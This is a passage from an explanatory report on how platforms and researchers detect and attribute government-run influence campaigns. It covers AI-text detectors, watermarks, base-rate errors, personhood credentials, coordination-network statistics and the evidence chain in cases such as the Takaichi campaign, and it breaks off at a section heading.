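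With each detector set to flag about 5% of human passages at every length, Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens and 11% at ten. The simplest detector caught under 4% at ten tokens, a smaller share than it flagged of human passages. When the 200-token threshold was applied to ten-token passages, Binoculars flagged 29% of the human ones. These are older methods that use small models, and better ones exist for social media, but any method has less evidence in a short comment.

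| Detector and material | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, long English documents | 0.01% | 97% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens of English | about 5% | 59% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens of English | about 5% | 22% |
| Binoculars, 10 tokens of English | about 5% | 11% |
| Fakespot, an English-trained detector, on Kazakh | 26% | 35% |
| TMR, an English-trained detector, on Kazakh | 81% | 52% |
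| Ozaman's detector, made for Kazakh | 0.9% | 85% |

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), the source of the Kazakh results, used human passages published before ChatGPT's release. TMR flagged human writing more often than machine writing. With stricter thresholds, set to flag about 1% of human text, none of the five English-trained detectors caught more than 1.3% of machine passages. Ozaman's own detector caught 85% of text from models it had trained on, but only 61% of text from two models built for Kazakh. A government with its own models, in a language that detector companies ignore, would therefore be among the hardest to catch with text detectors.

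Detection accuracy varies in other languages. The best detector from Trokhymovych and colleagues did well in 16 languages but reached an AUC of only 0.73 in Chinese. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that older statistical methods largely failed on scripts such as Chinese and Arabic, while its own method missed about 9% of machine texts across 18 languages and wrongly flagged almost no human texts.

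Detection is also less reliable when a person and a model both contributed to a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of fully AI-written texts, but only 81% of those in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas. Detectors also disagree about such cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed on 118. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positives were rare when the researchers counted only the label "AI", but rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts. Rewriting generated text generally weakens all these signals.

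Detectors misjudge some people's writing more often than others'. *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that detectors tended to mistake formal, formulaic or unusually tidy human writing for AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran 33,216 Reddit posts, each cut to 300 words, through a detector, which flagged 1.7% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.2% of the others.

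### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a company builds into its model's output so that it can recognise the text later. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and redraws the division at every step. The model then leans slightly towards green words wherever several would do. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green words. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the test, which compares that count with what chance would produce:

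*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a surplus that arises by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones has a *z* of 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. A comment of 20 tokens with 13 green ones has the same proportion of green but a *z* of only 1.3, and about one unmarked comment in eight would score at least that high. The test is also weaker where there is little choice of wording, as in a date or a set phrase.

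Companies adopted text watermarks more widely in 2026, probably in part because of European duties to label AI content. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) reported that Google had a text watermark but found none at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but held it back, partly because it worried the watermark would stigmatise people writing in a second language. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Anthropic now uses Google's SynthID-Text approach to mark text by default from models released after 2 August 2026, and by November had extended this to some older models. OpenAI has started to mark some ChatGPT text, according to the website Vappingo.

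Watermarking seems to do little harm to text quality. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google compared feedback on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant drop in quality. Access is a bigger obstacle for moderators, because Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organisations and Google's was open only to approved professionals in 2025. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that deployed detectors return only a yes or a no, so even approved users can't see how strong the evidence is. In a test reported in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), an open-source version of SynthID clearly recognised only 20% of watermarked texts.

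A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model wrote a text, because the false alarm rate can be calculated. The absence of a watermark means very little, because editing can remove it and some models never add one. Anthropic says its watermark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite. Open-weight models need not carry a watermark, and the Chinese police user described running such models in-house.

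### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a state runs 5,000 of a platform's million accounts, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the state's accounts and 95% of the genuine ones. It flags 4,750 of the state's accounts but also 49,750 of the 995,000 genuine ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

The cause is the base rate, the share of accounts that are actually fake. Here it is 0.5%, so a detector that wrongly flags a small share of genuine users still flags far more of them than fake accounts, even if it catches most of the fakes.

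| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,750 | 49,750 | 9% |
| The detector catches every state account | 5,000 | 49,750 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine accounts | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| The state runs 500 accounts | 475 | 49,975 | 1% |
| The state runs 50,000 accounts | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |

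Reducing false accusations against genuine people helps far more than catching more of the state's accounts, which makes little difference. Gemini's false positive rate of 0.01% on long documents would be low enough, but the same rate should not be expected on short comments in Kazakh. In a similar case where 5% of submitted texts came from a machine, Ozaman found that 93% of the texts Fakespot flagged would be by honest writers.

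Running a second detector on the flagged accounts would raise the share of correct flags to about 64%, if it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. The mistakes would probably overlap, since many detectors struggle with the same short or formulaic texts. People could check the flags instead. At ten minutes each, the 54,500 accounts in the first row would take about 9,000 hours, or a year's work for four to five people, which a large platform could afford. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against banning accounts automatically and recommend that a person review each case.

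### Ordinary people write with AI too

That example assumed a detector that recognises state-run accounts, but text detectors recognise machine writing, which is much more common. Suppose 10% of the 995,000 genuine users have a chatbot write or tidy their posts, and all 5,000 state accounts use one too. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag 99,500 genuine users as well as the 5,000 state accounts, so fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts would be state-run.

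The 10% is only an assumption, but AI writing has become common in American newspapers and among university applicants. Most of the accounts in Yang and Menczer's sample of 100 also seemed to belong to real people. A farmer who speaks a minority language at home might well ask a chatbot to put his objections to the dam into the national language. If the moderator removed every AI-written comment, the farmer's could be removed along with Marta's.

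A detector of AI text would also miss campaigns that people write, such as Zhanggong's. In the Philippines it might have flagged the comments, but they alone would not have shown whether they came from a campaign or from an enthusiastic supporter of Marcos.

### Proving that someone is a person

Platforms could instead ask users to show that they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a digital credential for this purpose in *Personhood credentials*. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such a system, describes one with an issuer, a user and a service provider. The issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps using an official document or an iris scan. When a service such as Facebook asks for proof, the user's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true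 without revealing anything else. Facebook learns that a person holds the account, but not which person.

If each person could open only one account per platform, large networks would need many more people. The 300 operators in the Chinese police user's province, for example, could run only 300 accounts on each platform unless they borrowed or bought other people's credentials.

The main objection is privacy. Inspecting documents or scanning eyes leaves a list of who has enrolled, which thieves could steal or a government could demand. A critic who now posts without identifying herself to anyone would have to trust the issuer. Supporters reply that the cryptography can keep the issuer from seeing where she uses the credential and stop services from combining their records, which protects her more than sending each platform a passport photo. Credentials can't hide a writing style, though.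 Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, and 69% for very active users.

The cryptography also doesn't protect against a dishonest issuer. If the government that runs the personas also issues the credentials, it can make two hundred for Marta and her colleagues and refuse one to the farmer. Several independent issuers would help, but only in countries where the government doesn't control them all. Zhanggong's commenters were real people, so they would all have qualified for credentials.

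## How is coordination between accounts detected?

A fake persona like Marta can pass for an ordinary retired schoolteacher, but the ministry needs two hundred personas to promote the same dam, and independent people rarely behave so much alike. Researchers therefore compare accounts and look for similarities too strong to be coincidence. This method can detect coordination whether people or language models write the posts.

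### Building a coordination network

Most studies use some version of a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out in general form. It has five steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a recorded action that a campaign would probably repeat. Researchers have used shared links, hashtags, posting times, reposts, images and near-identical text.
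2. Count how often each account used each item, such as each link, and give rare items more weight.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Connect the pairs that are too similar to be independent.
5. Find the clusters of connected accounts and read what they posted.

The usual weight, called TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times an account used an item by a measure of the item's rarity. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, calculate it like this:

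*x* = *c* × ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

Here *c* is the number of times the account used the item, *N* is the number of accounts in the data, and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 100,000 accounts, a link that half of them shared gets a weight of 1.1 per use, and a link that ten of them shared gets 9.2.

Each account now has a list of weights, with a zero for every item it never used. If *a* and *b* are two accounts' weights for the same item, their cosine similarity is:

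*s* = Σ*ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

The sums run over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions. Two accounts that each shared 20 equally rare links, five of them in common, score 5/20, or 0.25.

### How much overlap is chance?

Sharing many of the same links doesn't prove that somebody is directing two accounts, because it can happen by chance when many accounts are compared. Suppose 100,000 accounts each share 20 links out of 10,000, and all the links are equally popular. The chance that two particular accounts have five or more links in common is about 3 in 10 billion, but 100,000 accounts make 5 billion pairs, so one or two pairs should overlap that much.

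| Links in common | Chance for one pair | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8 in a million | about 38,000 |
| 4 or more | 6 in 100 million | about 280 |
| 5 or more | 3 in 10 billion | 1 or 2 |
| 6 or more | 1 in a trillion | 0.005 |

One such pair is therefore weak evidence. But if the ministry's two hundred personas all shared the same five links, they would form 19,900 connected pairs, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

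Some real links are more popular than others. Suppose each account has a 50% chance of sharing each of ten popular links, and also shares 15 of the others. About 8% of all pairs, or roughly 400 million, would then have five or more links in common even if nobody were coordinating. The weights correct for much of this. If two accounts each shared five popular links and 15 others, their similarity is about 0.01 when they have only the popular links in common, and about 0.33 when they instead have five of the rarer links in common.

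Researchers often deal with the remaining coincidences by keeping only the most similar pairs of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1% in three of their case studies. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept the top 0.001% and then inspected the clusters by hand. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also removed accounts that resembled few others, to avoid accusing genuine users. However, a percentage cut-off always keeps some pairs, even on a platform where nobody is coordinating.

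### Comparing accounts with chance

A null model avoids this problem by estimating how similar two accounts would be if they acted independently. Silva and colleagues start from a table with one row for each time an account used an item. Shuffling the column of items preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but randomizes which accounts used which items. A full shuffle for every comparison would take too long, so they approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. A pair's p-value is roughly the share of draws at least as similar as the real pair.

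How unusual a given hashtag similarity is depends on how active the accounts are. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of random draws were as similar as the less active pair, but over 90% were as similar as the more active pair. Very active accounts use so many popular hashtags that they resemble one another even without coordination. In the null model, typical similarity rises from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

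With 100,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 100,000, so about 50,000 of 5 billion pairs would reach it by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore multiply a pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, and then multiply the results across all of an account's partners. The final product ranks accounts by how suspicious they are, but it is not the probability that an account is innocent, because reposts, hashtags and links are not independent, and neither are an account's partners.

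The result also depends on what the researcher counts as chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested whether accounts used the same items closer together in time than chance would predict. They compared four models of chance, known as null models. One assumes only that people post at some point during the period covered by the data. Another preserves each account's daily routine, and a third preserves the rise and fall of attention to each item. Across 26 known operations and seven types of action, detection should be easy in 84% of cases under the first of these models and in 36% under the third, which allows for items going viral.

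Iannucci and colleagues also worked out how large a campaign has to be before it stands out. They score each pair by −ln *p*, which averages 1 for independent accounts. If the average for a group of *k* accounts among *n* is higher than 1 by an amount *μ*, a standard method can detect the group when:

*μ* > √*n* / (*k* − 1)

To detect 200 personas among 100,000 accounts, *μ* has to exceed about 1.6, a typical p-value of 0.075 for each pair. For 20 personas it has to exceed 16.6, a typical p-value of about 2 in 100 million. A large campaign can therefore be detected from many mild similarities between its accounts, while the accounts in a small one have to behave far more alike. The formula assumes a single group, independent pairs and a test of every pair, so real thresholds will differ.

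### Tests on known campaigns

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data, using a different trace for each. They had no list of true campaign accounts, so they judged the clusters by reading them. Six accounts swapped usernames from opposing camps, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect money from both sides. Among accounts that reposted the same tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war, one group supported the organisation and another attacked it. When the researchers looked for accounts promoting cryptocurrencies at the same times, many of the clusters they found were advertising something else. In two of the three cases where they could check, a bot detector gave most of the coordinated accounts scores typical of humans.

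In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) checked their results against Twitter's own labels. They used 49 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to operations from China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and about 13 million tweets from other accounts that had discussed similar subjects at the same time. With the thresholds used in earlier studies, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the trace, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they used the labels to choose the best thresholds, the range rose to between 0.52 and 0.72.

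Detection worked better when it was based on how many other accounts each account resembled, and how well connected those accounts were, than on how strongly it resembled any one of them. Two friends may share nearly everything with each other, while a campaign account moderately resembles dozens of others. Combining five traces also helped, because operations differed in which traces connected their accounts. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, whereas the combined network included at least 84% of the accounts in every operation. The combined network's AUC was about 0.84.

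Luceri and colleagues then trained a classifier on accounts' positions in the combined network, which raised the AUC to about 0.95. In a harder test that mixed all the countries, the classifier found 70% of the accounts that belonged to an operation, and 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to one. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in 450 ordinary accounts, even if the test covered every ordinary account in the data. At these rates, on a platform with a million accounts, 5,000 of them run by a state, it would flag 3,500 correctly and about 2,200 wrongly.

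A classifier may also do worse on campaigns unlike those in its training data. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that performance fell when the test included new campaigns or legitimate communities.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luceri and colleagues, thresholds from earlier studies | Six countries or groups of countries | AUC 0.47 to 0.61 |
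| Luceri and colleagues, five traces combined | The same | AUC about 0.84 |
| Luceri and colleagues, trained classifier | The same | AUC about 0.95 |
| Silva and colleagues, null model, no training | Nine operations | AUC about 0.75 on average, from 0.34 to 1.0 |
| Iannucci and colleagues, timing of shared actions | 26 operations | Median F1 of 0.40 |

The variation in results between operations may matter more than the averages. The null model of Silva and colleagues ranked the accounts of one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly but did worse than guessing on an Iranian one. It also excluded accounts with too little activity to compare. By their figures, this left about half of the operations' accounts but fewer than 4% of the ordinary ones, so about half of the ranked accounts belonged to an operation. That share would be far smaller for an investigator starting on a real platform.

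F1, the measure in the last row, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method finds. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median of 0.39 on the same operations. Iannucci and colleagues scored 0.62 using only reposts, but they gave their method the number of accounts to find, which an investigator wouldn't know.

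They also found unusually dense clusters in nearly every network, including many where the cluster was not the influence operation. A tight cluster is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

### The trouble with lists of removed accounts

Nearly all these scores count the accounts Twitter removed as the campaign and a sample of other accounts as genuine. Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter's method for identifying the accounts is opaque. If it mainly caught careless operators, a detector could score well while missing careful ones. Iannucci and colleagues found a possible sign of this when their simplest null models, which ignore people's daily routines, recovered the operations best. They suggest that better-hidden accounts may be missing from the data.

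Their other explanation is that researchers collected the two groups of accounts differently. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) built the collection of 26 operations that both 2026 studies used, and they describe its faults in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. The collection contains everything each campaign account ever posted, including any posts from before someone hijacked the account, but only a short stretch of each comparison account's history, capped at 100 posts. A detector might therefore partly learn to tell long records from short ones.

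Seckin and colleagues chose comparison accounts that had used the same hashtags as the campaign on the same dates. Some of these could be spammers working together to promote cryptocurrency. The data labels them as ordinary users, so a detector that correctly flagged them as coordinated would be penalized for an error. A campaign that used few hashtags would also have a poor comparison group.

The choice of comparison group can change a conclusion. Luceri and colleagues thought their map of accounts hinted at cooperation between states. According to Iannucci and colleagues, a 2025 study led by Pantè, one of Luceri's co-authors, included ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of the cooperation that earlier work had suggested.

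Court records, such as those naming the South Korean agents' accounts, are a firmer basis for testing, but few campaigns end up in court. The campaigns that Luceri and colleagues studied end in 2020, before ChatGPT, so the method's scores don't measure how well it works on personas run by language models.

### Tests on campaigns written by language models

Researchers have few confirmed AI-run campaigns to study, so they build their own. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had a language model write campaigns about fictional events, then inserted them into a copy of real data from 195 Telegram channels. They published nothing on Telegram. Each campaign had five to 20 invented channels that mixed its message with ordinary news posts. Because the researchers had created these channels, they knew which ones to look for.

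Detectors that looked for a single surface feature, such as identical text or simultaneous posting, worked only on campaigns that had that feature. Searching for identical text found every channel that copied its messages, but did no better than guessing when each channel posted its own version. Searching for simultaneous posts reached an AUC of at least 0.95 on synchronised campaigns and roughly 0.5 (chance level) on others.

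Comparing meaning worked much better. A program converts each message into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. This detected every busy campaign with an AUC of 1.00, including those that mixed English and Russian. Quiet campaigns with vague messages still scored 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign, because ordinary channels that relay the same news agencies looked just as similar.

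Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns on a simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote nearly all the ordinary posts too. Every detector failed there, and even the comparison of meaning reached only about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. This is mainly a reason to be cautious about testing detectors in simulations, but if genuine users write more of their posts with chatbots, ordinary posts on real platforms could also become somewhat more alike, making campaigns harder to detect.

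An earlier simulation was more encouraging. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten campaign agents on a small simulated platform with 40 ordinary ones. They gave the campaign agents a candidate and a hashtag to promote, but didn't tell them how to cooperate. The average text similarity of the campaign agents' posts was about 0.9, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary agents, and their reposts overlapped about three times as much. Telling the campaign agents who their teammates were raised the share of their reposts that went to teammates from 82% to 96%. The study didn't test a detector, and ten agents with the same instructions and hashtag may be more alike than the accounts in a real campaign.

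*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-run campaigns have to be studied as collective behaviour over time, because each post may look normal. Its simulation of up to 100,000 agents measures the campaigns' influence but does not test detection.

### Which traces survive rewording

Even when a campaign varies its wording, its accounts have to keep returning to the same purpose. The evidence that this repetition can reveal coordination is good for busy campaigns, at least in simulation, but poor for quiet ones.

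The accounts also have to choose whom to repost, answer or attack. Reposts were the most informative signal in Luceri and colleagues' classifier and in Iannucci and colleagues' timing tests. They also distinguished the campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. Nobody has yet shown that reposts expose a large campaign run by current language models.

Timing is less dependable. Posting during office hours exposed the South Korean agents, but software can post at any hour, and genuine users also post at the same time when news breaks.

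Infrastructure, such as websites, usernames and the software behind the accounts, is convincing evidence when investigators can find it. The registration dates of the fox8 botnet's websites were one clue. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 13.7% of 27,270 agents showed at least one sign of sharing an operator with another agent, such as numbered names or identical posts. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted the same message 2,411 times. The 13.7% figure is probably too high because it includes agents that only replied to their own posts. Both examples involve careless operators, and outsiders can see little of a careful operator's infrastructure.

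### Campaigns and genuine movements

Genuine groups coordinate too. In data from one day before the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found was 404 accounts posting identical sequences of hashtags. The accounts were using Backfire Trump, an app that automatically posted a message to the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The method couldn't show whether the accounts belonged to people who had chosen to install the app, and Pacheco and colleagues state that it doesn't identify the intent or authenticity of coordination.

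Other innocent groups would look much the same. Fans of a singer may agree to post a hashtag at noon so that it trends, and a congregation may share the same verse every Sunday morning. Similar patterns can also arise without any plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends produce them through emotion or shared identity. A news site's share button can also fill a platform with identical messages from strangers.

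A null model helps distinguish viral trends from coordination because it accounts for how popular each item is. It doesn't help with a fan club, whose members really are acting together. The calculation can show that accounts are not independent, but not whether they are honest about who they are.

Many coordinated accounts also have nothing to do with politics. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which had published 495 million posts in about two years. The title describes their activity, and most of them probably did not belong to a government, despite the network's size and language.

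### Judging behaviour instead of content

Meta's policy of acting on how accounts behave, regardless of what they say, has advantages. The company doesn't have to decide whether the dam is safe, and it can apply the same rule to the ministry's personas and to those of a foreign government that opposes the dam. The rule also covers a campaign that posts only accurate figures.

The rule of ignoring content is harder to follow when a model rewords every message, because the most effective remaining detector compares what the messages mean. This detector may still be neutral between opinions, since it checks only whether accounts say the same thing, but it is more likely to flag groups whose members naturally say similar things.

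A detection rule that mentions no political view can still flag one side far more than the other, and the side flagged more can change with the method. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured this effect. With a threshold low enough to catch 80% of a quiet campaign, a detector that compares meaning wrongly flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war with Iran, a detector based on shared wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels (only five of eight) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

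Coordinated accounts are harder to separate from ordinary ones when a campaign succeeds, because the people it persuades start to repeat its message. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes how sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state's operation. In the simulated Telegram, between 10 and 15 ordinary channels restated a campaign's story in their own words. In one set of runs, the detector flagged 11 of 15 such channels, but it also flagged about half of the others.

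Behaviour is an even weaker guide when a government works through real people. If the ministry pays forty residents to praise the dam, and the farmers' association asks forty members to oppose it, both groups may post at similar times, share the same links and repeat the same arguments. The moderator can see from the network that there are two groups, but the posts may not show which one is working for the government, because they may contain no trace of who asked people to post or whether they were paid. She would have to find that out some other way.

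## How is a campaign traced to a government, and who can do it?

The moderator can't see the ministry's bank transfers, so she doesn't know which forty residents it paid. Even investigators with far more resources rarely see such records, so they usually have to infer the sponsor from weaker evidence, some of which an operator can fake.

### Ranking the evidence

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes who registered a website, which server hosts it and who paid for it. Behavioural evidence is how the accounts act, including whether they coordinate. Contextual evidence is what a campaign publishes, when it publishes and who would benefit. Each type can come from public sources, a company's private records or secret intelligence. According to the paper, financial records are often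 the strongest indicator but also the hardest to get, because companies hold most of them and release them mainly to the police.

The table gives a rough ranking, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Court records based on seized files or testimony | Names, orders and employers | An indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors may have political motives |
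| Payments and contracts | Who paid whom, and for what service | The trail may stop at an intermediary, or the money may have paid for something else |
| Leaked internal documents | How an office works and whom it reports to | Someone may have forged them or released only some of them |
| Prompts sent to a model company | What a user planned and reported | Users exaggerate, and may misstate whom they work for |
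| Websites, servers and login records | That one operator controls several sites or accounts | Unrelated sites share servers, and VPNs (services that reroute a connection) hide locations |
| Working hours and language | A likely country | Millions of innocent people share them, and operators can imitate them |
| Who benefits | A possible motive | Several governments and many sincere people may want the same thing |

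The ranking of evidence depends on how well investigators have checked it. The Zhanggong emails are better evidence than an untested indictment because King and colleagues could find on Weibo the accounts named in the emails. Leaks can be forged, and the Russian operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT to forge some.

One group of ChatGPT users wrote to American officials and policy analysts, claiming to work for a Hong Kong consulting firm. They typed their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, although Hong Kong uses traditional ones, and mostly worked mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded from this that they were probably on the mainland.

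The operators behind the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. But an article on the institute's website, written without ChatGPT, mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages. OpenAI thought this was a machine translation error. A good language model would not make that mistake, so such clues will probably become rarer in published text and remain mainly in prompts. An operator could also plant such a clue. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns of "false flag" campaigns, which one country designs to look like another's.

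### How clues add up

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbouring country runs the personas opposing the dam, then notices that they post during that country's office hours. If 90% of campaigns run from that country would post during those hours, compared with 30% of other campaigns, the clue is three times as likely if the suspicion is right. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Two more independent clues of the same strength would raise it to 75%. A contract that was 500 times as likely if the suspicion were right would raise it from 10% to 98% on its own.

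Clues are often not independent, though. Office hours, language and public holidays all point to where the operators live, so finding all three adds little to finding one. A marketing firm in the neighbouring capital, working for a cement company, would leave the same three clues as the government.

Some technical clues add almost nothing to an attribution. Smith and colleagues examine the website of the Foundation for Combating Repression, a Russian organisation that spread a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site is registered to a "private person", shares a server with about 1,700 other sites, and uses free security certificates that require no proof of identity. The researchers accept that harmless sites often have these features, but argue that together they raise confidence. The features probably raise it very little, because many honest small websites have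 all of them. The main evidence is the foundation's known association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency.

A shared analytics code is much better evidence, because it sends visitor figures from several websites to the same account. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used these codes, along with server records, to find replacement sites. It counted a site as RT's only if at least two technical indicators matched.

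### The Takaichi campaign, link by link

Outsiders can follow the evidence against the campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi unusually closely, because OpenAI published most of the links in the chain.

1. **The prompts.** In mid-October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and it refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report whose five topics matched five of the six in the plan.
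2. **A rare hashtag.** The report listed hashtags that the operation had launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". Investigators searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October.
3. **The dates.** A YouTube channel that used the hashtag opened on 27 October, and a Pixiv account published everything it ever posted that day. A Blogspot account that used it also dated from October.
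4. **Reused images.** In November, accounts posted the same memes with a new version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. The YouTube channel uploaded one video three times, first with an English title, then with the old hashtag and finally with the new one. This suggests that the same operators had corrected their Japanese.
5. **An account with a past.** One X account posted the original hashtag five times on 19 November. Its only earlier posts were nine replies in January to Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, who had quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted both. Earlier campaigns against them had been tied to Chinese public security forces.
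6. **The older network.** The user's prompts also mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published private information about more than 20 dissidents. The same name appears in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023.

The first four links are strong. The user is unlikely to have copied the hashtag from someone else's posts, because those posts had almost no audience and the user had asked for the plan before they appeared. The fifth link is weaker because it depends on one account, and people buy and sell old accounts. For the sixth, anyone who had visited the website could have known its name, though the user also described its purpose.

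The connection with law enforcement partly depends on Meta's earlier finding. Smith and colleagues note that platforms usually don't publish the technical data behind their attributions, so anyone who relies on them has to trust the company. OpenAI's report also gives no separate proof of the user's job. An American court case offers some independent support. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents with fake accounts, hacking into livestreams and trying to recruit influencers, and the user later described similar methods.

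OpenAI said it couldn't prove or disprove all of the user's claims, because checking some would require platforms' private records and others concerned events offline. It found an X account that in August 2023 had falsely announced the death of the activist Jie Lijian. Voice of America reported that the same story spread on the Chinese internet that month, but OpenAI would not attribute the account to any particular operation. The evidence also doesn't show who approved the campaign against Takaichi or how senior they were.

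### What "linked to" means

Public attributions differ in how much they claim. Smith and colleagues describe four degrees of precision, which fit cases from several countries.

| What investigators claim | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operators are in a certain country | Tariff cartoons by accounts that "likely originated in China" | Whether any institution was involved |
| The operators are associated with an organisation | A ChatGPT user "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" | Whether the organisation ordered the work |
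| The organisation acts for a government | Clock Tower X, which registered as working on Israel's behalf | Who chose the content |
| Named people did the work under a known authority | South Korean agents identified in court files | How far up the orders went |

"Linked to" has no fixed meaning. The link may be a payroll record or a shared hashtag, so readers have to look at the evidence. "Likely" expresses a probability. On the British government's scale, for example, "unlikely" means 25% to 35% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

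"Confidence" usually describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a conclusion is true. Microsoft defines high confidence as a judgement that generally rests on high-quality information and can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or questionable. Smith and colleagues place several such scales on a range from 0 to 100, with Microsoft's "high confidence" at 60 to 79, but Microsoft's paper gives no numbers. High confidence doesn't always mean high probability. For example, an investigator could have excellent evidence that one of two firms ran Marta but no way to tell which, and would then be highly confident that each firm had a 50% chance of being responsible.

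Smith and colleagues also adapt a scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey developed for cyberattacks. A campaign that a patriotic club ran through fake accounts would be "state-encouraged" if officials merely repeated its claims, "state-shaped" if they had informal contact with the club, "state-coordinated" if they covertly gave it technical help, and "state-ordered" if they directly commanded it. Smith and colleagues judge with high confidence that Russia's role in one campaign about corruption in Ukraine fell between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". These labels don't settle whether a state is responsible under international law, which Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) treats as a separate question.

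### Who can see what

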